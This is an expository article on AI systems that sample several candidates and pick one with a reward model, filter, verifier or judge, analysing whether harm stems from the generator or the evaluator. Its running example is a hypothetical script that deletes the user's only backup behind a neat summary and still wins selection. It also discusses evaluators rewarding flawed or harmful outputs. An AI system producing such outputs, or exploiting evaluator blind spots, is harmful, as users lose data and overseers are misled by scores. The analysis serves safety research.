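# Whether misalignment lies in the proposal distribution or the evaluator

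## Systems that generate candidates and then score them

A language model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different answers, because it picks each word partly at random. Many AI systems use this variation by having the model write several answers, scoring each with a second component, and returning one that scored well. The result is often better than a single attempt. But when such a system returns something harmful, the fault may lie in what the model wrote, in how the second component scored it, or in how the two combine. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users want, or would want if they saw the consequences. When the system has two parts, it may be unclear which part is misaligned.

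### One request, step by step

A prompt consists of the user's words and any instructions the developer has put before them. The generator is the model that writes outputs in response. For a given prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities make up the proposal distribution. Nobody can see this distribution directly, so the developer sees only n outputs drawn from it, called candidates. An evaluator gives each candidate a score or a verdict, a selection rule uses these to choose one, and the system returns it. A developer can change the proposal distribution without changing the model by rewriting the instructions or changing the sampling settings.

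The simplest system of this kind is best-of-n, which draws n independent candidates and returns the one with the highest score. For example, if a user says their disk is full and asks for a script to free some space, the system might draw four candidate scripts and return the one that scores highest.

| Candidate | What the script does | Probability per draw | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
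| A | Lists the largest files and asks before deleting any | 40% | 6.9 | 9 |
| B | Deletes temporary files older than 30 days | 35% | 7.4 | 8 |
| C | Deletes temporary files and the user's only backup, then prints a neat summary | 5% | 8.2 | 1 |
| D | Prints general advice and deletes nothing | 20% | 3.1 | 3 |

The proxy score is the one the evaluator gives. The true score is the one the output deserves by the standard that matters, which here might be the user's opinion of the script a week after running it. Best-of-4 returns C, and the user loses the backup. Without C in the batch, it would have returned B. That would also have been a scoring error, since A has a higher true score than B, but it would have done little harm.

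In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the true score of an output y for a prompt x as u(x, y) and the learned score as r̂(x, y). Best-of-n returns whichever of y₁, …, yₙ has the largest r̂. The user cares about u, but the system uses r̂ because it has no access to u when it chooses.

Sampling more outputs helps only if the generator sometimes produces a good one. Coverage is the probability that the generator assigns to good outputs. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 5%, this is 64% with twenty attempts and over 99% with a hundred. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share grows roughly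 with the logarithm of the number of attempts in several domains where a program can check the answers.

Pass@k gives full credit if any of the k candidates is correct, so it measures what the system could do with a perfect evaluator. The same formula gives the chance that a batch contains a particular bad output. Script C has a 5% chance of appearing on each draw, so it appears in about 19% of batches of four, and the evaluator in the table selects it every time it appears.

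### Other ways to select

Best-of-n is a form of reranking, which means sorting existing outputs by score. The outputs may come from several models or prompts, and the system may return the top few instead of one.

A filter accepts or rejects each candidate. The system returns one that passes, and if none passes, it tries again or declines. The AI company Anthropic put such filters around Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. They flag potentially dangerous inputs and outputs, particularly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sometimes flag ordinary content.

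Filter-then-rank systems use both kinds of evaluator in turn. Anthropic reported that a model solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that grade each fix, in single attempts. The same model reached 82.0% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded every patch that broke the tests visible in the repository, and had an internal scoring model pick the best of the rest. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a voting variant, in which a verifier first discards doubtful lines of reasoning and a vote among the rest decides the answer.

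Beam search applies the evaluator earlier, to unfinished outputs. It extends several partial answers by a step, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. Tree search also scores partial answers, but it keeps a record of the branches it has opened and can return to an earlier one. Both methods depend on an evaluator that can judge partial answers. Niu and colleagues note that a noisy evaluator cuts off promising branches.

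*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compared several selection rules on competition mathematics problems, using the same generator and verifier throughout. One step-by-step attempt per problem gave 30.6% correct. Best-of-64, in a version that pools the scores of solutions with the same final answer, gave 42.4%. A majority vote over 64 solutions, without the verifier, gave 44.6%, and beam search gave 51.8%. Using the verifier to score finished solutions was therefore slightly less accurate than majority voting, while using it to steer partial solutions was considerably more accurate. This is not a clean test of the verifier, because beam search also changes which solutions get written. Still, changing the rule from best-of-64 to beam search raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points with the same generator and verifier.

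In some newer systems, the evaluator partly determines the proposal distribution, so a scoring mistake in one round can lead to a bad candidate in the next. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a competitive-programming system in which each of several parallel threads writes a solution, the same model judges that solution several times, and a negative verdict goes into the prompt for the next attempt. When two solutions score equally, the system takes the one from the earlier round, because a wrong verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct solution. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) also uses a verifier's judgments to write new candidates, but keeps the previous top candidate in the pool and selects again by the original criteria.

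### Kinds of evaluator

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. In the standard statistical model, as Liu and colleagues set it out, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A scores one point higher, people are predicted to prefer it about 73% of the time; if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore indicate which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable, which makes a reward model better suited to ranking answers than to filtering out bad ones. Its typical errors come from features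 that accompanied quality in the training comparisons. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated outputs that score well but that people judge to be poor.

A learned verifier resembles a reward model, but it is trained on labels that mark answers or single steps as right or wrong. Ideally its score is a probability, so that four in five of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. Often the scores do not match the share of correct answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) attributes much of this mismatch to scoring each candidate alone. A verifier that read all the candidates together had better-matched scores and picked correct answers more often. Some verifiers replace a check that would be slow or expensive to run. The one in *SWE-Master* (2026), a project on coding agents, reads a patch and the relevant tests, writes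 a simulated test report and predicts the reward. It does this three times for each attempt. Because it does not run the code, it may accept a patch that only resembles a working one.

Unit tests do run the code, but only on particular inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong or do damage that no test checks for. Script C in the table would pass a test that measured only free disk space. Tests can also reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI, on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, lists tests that need network access and software versions that clash with a task's stated requirements. It leaves such tasks out and runs 484 of the 500, with little effect on overall scores. Where no tests exist, a model can write them. A system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab drew ten candidate fixes for each problem, used model-written tests to cut them to three,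 and had a model choose the winner. But reliable tests are hard to write automatically, which *Scaling Reasoning Tokens* gives as a reason for having the model judge its own solutions.

A model judge is a language model instructed to grade an answer, compare two answers, or look for mistakes. It can evaluate nearly anything, including essays and safety plans that no program can test, but it can also reject good answers and accept bad ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a judge that failed in three runs to validate a valid proof. The proof relied on an assumption that mathematicians in the area take for granted. Even when given that assumption and a sketch of the solution, the judge at first raised two objections. It raised one of them because a web search had returned the same series expansion in another form, and it later recognised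 that objection as a false alarm. When the same model generates and judges an answer, whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake.

Some evaluators themselves generate candidates and then score them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a proof-checking system in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. If OSVerify misses an error, the fault may again lie in either step, since the first agent may not have proposed the error or the second may have rejected it.

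Proof checkers are the strictest evaluators in use. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the original proof, Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of formal text, and Lean's core program guaranteed that the formal proof was correct, which neither model could do. But if someone mistranslates the intended theorem into the formal language, Lean will accept a correct proof of something else. Most requests to AI systems, including the one for the disk-cleaning script, also come with no formal statement to prove.

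### Where these systems are in use

Coding tools offer the plainest examples. OpenAI's *Command line options* page for its coding agent Codex lists a setting, labeled "best-of-N", for one to four attempts at a task. The forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes the announcement of the feature, which says that the user picks the best approach. The evaluator is therefore human, and few users will read four long patches line by line.

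Some general assistants also use parallel computation. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, open to subscribers since December 2025, pursues several hypotheses at once, as Doshi wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025). GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Such systems need some way to combine their parallel attempts, but they can do this without scores, by voting or merging drafts.

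Research agents mostly run in loops of generating, evaluating and revising candidates. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist as a group of agents that generate, evaluate and refine scientific hypotheses. The mathematics agent Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with solving four of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems on its own and six of the ten research problems in a benchmark called FirstProof. Not all such agents end with a formal check. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two others, Danus and Ansatz, add intermediate claims to a shared store once a language model has reviewed them. Later steps of the argument then build on those claims.

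The same procedure produces training data when a developer samples many answers, keeps those that an evaluator accepts and trains a model on them. Among the methods that Niu and colleagues survey, STaR keeps the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers, ReST-EM repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and training, and BOND trains a model to reproduce much of the gain from best-of-n without having to draw n candidates for each answer. In Constitutional AI, which Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes two responses, an AI evaluator picks one, and the picks are used to train a reward model or the generator itself. Selection errors made while producing training data can carry over into the next model, whereas a selection error at deployment affects one user.

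### What misalignment would mean for each part

A generator is misaligned on a given kind of prompt if it gives too much probability to harmful outputs or too little to good ones. A shortage of good outputs can cause trouble even when harmful ones are no more common than they should be, because the evaluator can choose only from what the generator produces. If the generator almost never produced scripts A and B, even a flawless evaluator would usually have to choose between general advice and a script that deletes backups.

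An evaluator is misaligned if it scores some harmful outputs above harmless ones or, in the case of a filter, lets some harmful outputs through. Ranking C above the other three candidates meets this definition, though ranking B above A does not. The evaluator is misaligned even though it orders the other three tolerably well and might do respectably on a test of average accuracy. A system can have a misaligned proposal distribution, a misaligned evaluator, both or neither, and the output alone, a script that wipes a backup, does not reveal which.

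Developers need a way to tell which component is responsible when a system of this kind returns something harmful, because the remedies differ. A faulty generator calls for different training data or further safety training, while a faulty evaluator calls for better comparisons, more tests or a stricter filter, and perhaps for drawing fewer candidates in the meantime. A developer can often work on one component without changing the other. The medical verifier mentioned above, for example, works with any generator and leaves its weights unchanged.

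The split between generator and chooser also affects what a safety test measures. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would be flagged as potential harassment. That estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in production, where other safeguards also operate. It generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could materially change the risk. If that setting ends in a choice among attempts, a test of single attempts measures only the generator, not the chooser. Whether this matters depends on how often choosers rank the wrong candidate first.

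## What it means to say the fault lies in one component

When the best-of-4 system returned script C and the user lost a backup, one developer might blame the evaluator, which gave 8.2 to the worst script in the batch. Another might blame the generator for writing such a script at all. The two need not disagree, because "the fault lies in this component" can stand for at least four claims:

- The harmful output came from the generator.
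- A perfect evaluator would have stopped it.
- A harmless generator would never have offered it.
- Repairing one component would reduce harm more than spending the same effort on the other.

When the evaluator only selects among the generator's outputs, every harmful output comes from the generator, so this fact can't distinguish one failure from another. The claims about a perfect evaluator and a harmless generator are counterfactual. Each describes what would have happened to one request if one component had been different. The claim about repair concerns future requests and depends on both what went wrong and the resources needed to repair it.

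For script C, both counterfactual claims are true. A perfect evaluator would have put A first. If the generator had never written scripts that delete backups, the flawed evaluator would have picked B, so either change alone would have saved the backup.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which a lamp shines because it has a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of the five is missing, the lamp stays dark, so each is fully a cause, and *The causal pie model* puts the total at "500% causality". For the same reason, the shares of a disease that researchers attribute to different exposures can add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out.

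Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* quantifies this idea by defining a thing's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that thing. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. For script C, N is zero for both components, so each has a responsibility of 1.

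Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, because blame depends on what someone knew, or should have known, beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame in this sense applies most naturally to the people who built the system. A developer who had seen the evaluator overrate neat summaries is more to blame for script C than one who had no warning.

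### Swapping one component for a better one

Engineers test counterfactual claims by replacing one component's output with an ideal one, rerunning the rest of the system, and checking whether the failure disappears. Ng's practical guide *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) describes the procedure for a system that finds Siamese cats in photographs. A detector crops the picture to the cat, and a classifier names the breed. When the system gets a photograph wrong, the engineer crops it by hand and reruns the classifier. If the answer is now right, the error belongs to the detector, and otherwise to the classifier.

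This procedure attributes every error to exactly one component, but partly by convention. Sometimes the detector crops the image badly, but a skilled person could still recognise the cat. Ng calls such a case ambiguous, and the procedure attributes the error to the detector because the engineer corrects the detector's output first. Ng also concedes that when two components work in parallel, such as a self-driving car's detectors for cars and for pedestrians, correcting them in the other order may change the results slightly.

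The convention matters much more in a system that generates candidates and then selects one. Ng's procedure starts with the generator, because it runs first. A perfect generator would produce only harmless candidates, and even the worst evaluator would then pick a harmless one, so a developer following the procedure would attribute every harmful output to the generator. A developer who started with the evaluator would attribute nearly all of them to the evaluator, because a perfect evaluator fails only when none of the candidates is safe. In both cases the developer could predict the answer without examining the failure.

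An engineer can also make the corrections cumulative. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give an invented example of a face-recognition system with 85% accuracy. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1%, adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%, and further corrections bring it to 100%. The gains add up to the missing 15 points, but each is measured with the earlier corrections in place, so the share of the fault assigned to each component could depend on the order of the corrections.

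Swaps are more informative when they measure how much a correction would help over many cases. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured this for a photo-captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. In that system, a detector lists words that seem to fit the picture, a language model writes 500 captions from the list, and a reranker picks one. Paid workers corrected each component's output in turn, and other workers judged the final captions. Before any corrections, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

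Even so, these numbers don't establish the claim about repair, because they show how much a near-perfect component would help but not how much work it would take to build one. Some corrections also made captions worse. In one case the workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the word list, and the language model, which gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability, wrote about a person instead.

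### The odds of harm after a filter

For a filter, a short calculation shows how the two components combine. Suppose that for a given prompt a share h of the generator's candidates is harmful, and that the filter passes a fraction f of the harmful candidates and a fraction g of the harmless ones. A candidate is harmful and gets through with probability h × f. It is harmless and gets through with probability (1 − h) × g. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that an accepted candidate is harmful:

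odds of harm after the filter = h/(1 − h) × f/g

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The first factor is the generator's odds of harm, and the second is the filter's pass rate for harmful candidates divided by its pass rate for harmless ones. If 5% of candidates are harmful, the generator's odds are 1 to 19. A filter that passes 10% of harmful candidates and 90% of harmless ones multiplies those odds by 1/9. That gives odds of 1 to 171, which means 0.58% of the candidates that pass are harmful.

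The table follows 100,000 candidates through this system and through four altered versions of it.

| System | Harmful candidates | Harmful and accepted | Harmless and accepted | Harmful share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5,000 | 500 | 85,500 | 0.58% |
| Generator writes a tenth as many harmful candidates | 500 | 50 | 89,550 | 0.056% |
| Filter passes a tenth as many harmful candidates | 5,000 | 50 | 85,500 | 0.058% |
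| Both repairs | 500 | 5 | 89,550 | 0.0056% |
| Stricter filter that passes 1% of harmful and 45% of harmless candidates | 5,000 | 50 | 42,750 | 0.12% |

A tenfold improvement in either component brings the harmful share down to about 0.06%. The two results differ slightly because a generator that writes fewer harmful candidates writes more harmless ones in their place. For a system like this, saying that one component is the better one to repair means that improving it tenfold would take less effort.

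The last row shows why a tenfold improvement in a filter can be hard to get. A developer who raises the acceptance threshold will usually lose harmless candidates too, and here that loss doubles the harmful share compared with the clean repair. Varying the threshold produces a curve of such trade-offs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses that curve and the generator's coverage to derive how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable result.

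The two factors are also less independent than the formula suggests, because a filter's pass rates depend on the generator's output. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found on three sets of coding problems that tests accept a larger fraction of wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them. Presumably such a model's wrong programs are closer to being right. A developer who installs a better generator may therefore raise f while lowering h.

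### Why drawing again does not help

A developer might hope to lower the 0.58% by having the system redraw until something passes. In the example, each draw has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and accepted, an 85.5% chance of being harmless and accepted, and a 14% chance of being rejected. After a rejection the system is back where it started. The chance that it ends by returning something harmful is therefore

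0.5% × (1 + 0.14 + 0.14² + …) = 0.5% / 0.86 = 0.58%

With redrawing, fewer users receive no output. Redrawing doesn't change the harmful share of returned outputs, but it raises the share of requests that end in harm from 0.5% with a single draw to 0.58%.

Iyengar proves the general version for a system that draws N candidates and returns one at random from those that pass. If s is the chance that a draw passes and a is the chance that it passes and is correct, the system returns a correct answer with probability (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) × a/s. Only the first factor, the chance that at least one candidate passes, depends on N. The second, a/s, is the accuracy of accepted answers, and the system can't exceed it however many candidates it draws. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap between automatic and manual grading that persisted at every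 number of samples.

All this holds for one prompt at a time. Over a mixture of prompts, redrawing can increase the share of returned outputs that are harmful. Suppose that 99 prompts in 100 behave as in the example, and that on the remaining one 90% of candidates are harmful. With one draw per prompt, 0.69% of returned outputs are harmful. If the system redraws until every prompt has an answer, the share rises to 1.08%. The filter rejects most candidates on the bad prompts, so with a single draw the system usually returns nothing for them. With enough draws it returns an answer for all of them, and half of those answers are harmful.

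Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the filter and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. Easy problems produced a passing program within a few attempts. The remaining problems were harder, and programs that passed on them were more likely to be wrong. They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the filter. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

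### When the two repairs are not equivalent

The two tenfold repairs are equivalent when the system accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, but not when the evaluator ranks a batch. In the disk-cleaning example, best-of-4 returns C for about 19% of requests. If the developer retrains the generator to write C a tenth as often, the rate falls to 2%. If the developer corrects C's score from 8.2 to its true value of 1, the system returns C only when all four candidates are C, which happens about six times in a million. The gap between the two repairs widens as the batch grows.

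Iyengar shows that a ranker can be more or less accurate than a filter. A filter's accuracy is the average over all the answers it accepts, while a ranker that returns the top-scoring candidate has the accuracy of answers at the very top of the score range. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that a ranker applied after a filter may favour exactly the harmful candidates that the filter let through.

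Another exception arises when the generator produces no safe candidates for a prompt. A perfect filter can still avoid harm by returning nothing. A perfect ranker must return something, so it fails whenever all n candidates are harmful. If a share p of candidates is harmful, this happens with probability pⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 4, that is the same six in a million. For p = 90%, it is 66% with four candidates and still 12% with twenty. If every candidate is harmful, failure is certain. In that case a harmless generator would prevent the harm but a perfect ranker would not, so the fault lies with the generator, or with whoever decided that the system must always answer.

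An average success rate can hide prompts that a model almost never answers correctly. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even a perfect ranker would therefore fail on 39% of problems, about nine times as often as the average suggests. In the captioning system, workers found no good caption among the reranker's top ten for 19.2% of photographs, and improving the reranker alone could not have fixed those cases.

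Whether returning nothing counts as a failure is a separate decision. Iyengar counts it as one because the user wanted a correct answer, while Wachi and colleagues, who study safety, do not. Someone with a full disk can tolerate an empty answer, but someone asking what to do about a suspected poisoning may be harmed by one. Such cases weaken the claim that a perfect evaluator would have prevented the harm.

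Errors that both components share also break the equivalence. Suppose that of the 5,000 harmful candidates in the table, 4,500 are crude and the filter catches them all, while 500 are subtle and the filter passes them all. The overall pass rate is still 10%. The developer then trains the generator until the crude ones disappear. The harmful share of candidates falls tenfold, but the same 500 get through, and the harmful share of accepted outputs only drops from 0.58% to 0.56%. Evaluators do share errors with one another. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fool at least six of eight model judges. If training has left the generator with the same blind spots as the evaluator, a measured drop in harmful candidates may do very little to reduce the harmful outputs that are accepted.

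### Search errors and scoring errors

Researchers in speech recognition and translation had long divided faults differently. Their systems define a score for every possible output and then search for the output that scores highest. Such a system can fail because the search misses the highest-scoring output (a search error) or because a worse output scores higher than a better one (a scoring error). *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, calls the second kind "model error".

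Ng's guide gives a test for distinguishing search errors from scoring errors. When a speech recognition system transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots", the engineer computes the system's score for both sentences. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search failed to find it. If it scores the same or lower, the scoring function is at fault. The engineer repeats this for many mistakes and counts the errors of each kind. If 95% are scoring errors, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the mistakes.

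Any output better than the one returned can serve as the correct sentence, even if it isn't the best possible. Ng's other example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the reward function gives the pilot's landing a higher reward, the learning algorithm has failed to find a good landing. If not, the reward function measures the wrong thing. In the lecture slides, Ng checks the simulator before making this comparison. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, that suggests a fault in the simulator.

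*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) showed how the two kinds of error can hide each other. A translation model scores each translation by its probability under the model, and the usual beam search examines only a tiny part of the possibilities. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search guaranteed to find the top-scoring translation. Each added word can only lower the probability, so the program can drop an unfinished translation as soon as it scores below the best finished one so far.

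They ran the exact search on 2,169 sentences, translating from English into German. Beam search that kept ten partial translations missed the top-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and keeping a hundred still missed it for 53.6%. Although the exact search always found the top-scoring translation, it translated much worse. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. For 51.8% of the sentences, the top-scoring translation was empty.

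The system had worked because its search was too weak to find the outputs it scored highest. The fault also affected outputs that weren't empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many were only 30% to 50% as long. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct next word to all the others.

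Ng's test can miss this kind of fault because it compares only two outputs. Suppose the correct translation scores higher than the one beam search returned. The test classifies this as a search error, which suggests searching harder. But a harder search might return the empty translation, which can score higher than both.

In best-of-n, drawing candidates takes the place of the search. When script C is returned, the test rightly counts a scoring error, because C scores 8.2 and A scores only 6.9. If all four draws had produced D, the script that only prints advice, A would have scored higher than the returned output. The test would then have correctly counted a search error, since the generator had failed to produce A.

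The test is less reliable for harmful outputs. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring output in the batch, so if the safe output used for comparison was already in the batch, the returned one must have scored at least as high, and the test can only find a scoring error. The same is true of any pass/fail filter. The returned output has passed, so a safe alternative can at best tie with it, and Ng counts a tie against the scoring function.

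If the safe output comes from outside the batch, the result depends on which safe output the tester picks. A script that spares the backup and also prints a neat summary might score 8.5, and compared with that script, the same lost backup would count as a search error. Most prompts have many acceptable answers, so the tester should choose the safe output before looking at the scores, for instance by asking a competent person to write it.

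The test also cannot show that the generator produces harmful outputs too often. A search error means only that the search missed a higher-scoring output, and the test would give the same result whether the generator produced C on half its draws or a twentieth of them. The test can show that the evaluator scores a particular harmful output above a particular safe one, which is enough to call the evaluator misaligned. But finding such a pair requires already having the harmful output. If the generator had never produced C, developers might not have learned that the evaluator would give it 8.2 until they drew more candidates or installed a generator with more varied outputs.

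## How choosing among more candidates magnifies scoring errors

Drawing more candidates for a given prompt doesn't change the harmful share of returned outputs if the evaluator is a filter, but if it is a ranker, that share can rise many times over or fall close to zero. The generator limits how bad the result can get, and how close the system comes to that limit depends on the evaluator.

### The n-fold bound

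Suppose each draw from the generator has a probability e of being harmful. Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if the batch contains one. By the formula that gave script C's chance of appearing in a batch,

chance of returning a harmful output ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ n × e

The final step holds because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances.

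A rule's selection strength is the largest factor by which it can multiply an output's probability under the generator. For any rule that returns one of n independent draws, including best-of-n, that factor is at most n. The argument for this limit doesn't use scores, so it holds however bad the evaluator is, and even when a person picks a favourite. It doesn't cover beam search or systems that put the evaluator's verdicts into the next prompt, because there the evaluator influences what gets written.

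*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability of each output under best-of-n, and the same reasoning applies to a group of outputs with neighbouring scores. Suppose a share e of the generator's outputs are harmful and a share b score below them. The top score in the batch lies within or below the harmful group with probability (b + e)ⁿ, and below it with probability bⁿ, so best-of-n returns a harmful output with probability (b + e)ⁿ − bⁿ. The table shows this probability for a generator that writes harmful outputs 1% of the time.

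| Candidates drawn | Evaluator ranks harmful outputs first | Evaluator ranks them above 90% of outputs and below 9% | Evaluator ranks them last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.1% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 99% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With 500 candidates, the same generator yields a system that is harmful 99% of the time with one evaluator and practically never with another. An evaluator that scored at random would leave the rate at 1%, however many candidates it chose from. Developers can therefore check an evaluator by comparing the finished system's harm rate with the rate for a candidate picked at random. If the finished system is harmful more often, the evaluator is favouring harmful outputs.

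The check applies only to the batch size at which the developer runs it. In the middle column, harm peaks at ten candidates and almost vanishes by a hundred, because a batch of a hundred nearly always contains one of the 9% of outputs that score higher than the harmful ones. A developer who tests this system with ten candidates and deploys it with a hundred will find a fault that rarely causes harm in deployment. If the evaluator ranked harmful outputs first, the same developer would badly underestimate the danger.

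Improving the generator also lowers the harm rate by a smaller proportion when batches are large. If the evaluator ranks harmful outputs first, cutting e from 1% to 0.1% lowers the harm rate from 9.6% to 1.0% with ten candidates, but only from 99% to 39% with 500.

### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Many papers measure how strongly a system selects by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its output distribution from the generator's. Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor, and the divergence is the average natural logarithm (log) of that factor over the outputs the system returns. Best-of-n raises no output's probability more than n-fold, so the divergence can't exceed log n. A tighter bound is log n − (n − 1)/n, because most returned outputs gain less than the full factor.

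To derive the correction, we can rank each output by the share u of the generator's outputs that score below it. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws may produce it and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winner of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n. This average is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand.

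Researchers had often treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives each of two answers half the time, scored by an evaluator that prefers one of them. However many candidates the system draws, it can at most double the preferred answer's probability, so the divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. For the disk-cleaning scripts, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.55, but the formula gives 0.64.

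For long texts the gap is usually negligible, because two candidates are almost never identical. If no single output has a probability above one in a million, a bound proved by Beirami and colleagues limits the formula's error to 0.02 for a hundred candidates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models and shows that equality holds when every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

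The divergence measures how strongly a system selects, regardless of whether it selects well. At a hundred candidates, the bound is 3.6 whether the evaluator ranks harmful outputs first or last, but the system that ranks them first returns a harmful output 63% of the time.

Mroueh's results also suggest that very large batches add too little proxy score to justify the extra risk. If the scores of the generator's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, best-of-n can raise the average proxy score by at most σ × √(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)), which is 1.7σ for ten candidates and 3.4σ for a thousand. Going from ten to a thousand doubles this limit but raises the n-fold limit on the probability of a rare harm by a factor of 100. Win rates also flatten. According to Beirami and colleagues, even when the same evaluator judges the comparison, best-of-n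 beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91% for ten candidates and 99% for a hundred.

### Evaluator error against missing coverage

Larger batches include good outputs that smaller ones miss. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, express this benefit and the growing harm from scoring errors in one inequality.

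They judge a system by its win rate, the chance that its output has a higher true score than a single fresh draw from the generator, with ties counting half. They compare best-of-n with an expert, which can be any model one would like to match, and bound how far the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the expert's. The evaluator's error, d, is the chance that the proxy score and the true score disagree about which of two random outputs from the generator is better. Up to a constant factor, their Theorem 3 gives

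shortfall ≤ n × d × log(1/d) + missing coverage at M, where M = n / log(1/d)

Missing coverage at M is the total amount by which the expert's output probabilities exceed M times the generator's, counting only outputs where they do. Suppose an expert uses a method half the time and the generator uses it once in a thousand attempts. If the generator covers everything else the expert does, missing coverage at M = 100 is 0.5 − 100 × 0.001 = 0.4. At M = 500 it is zero, because 500 times the generator's probability equals the expert's.

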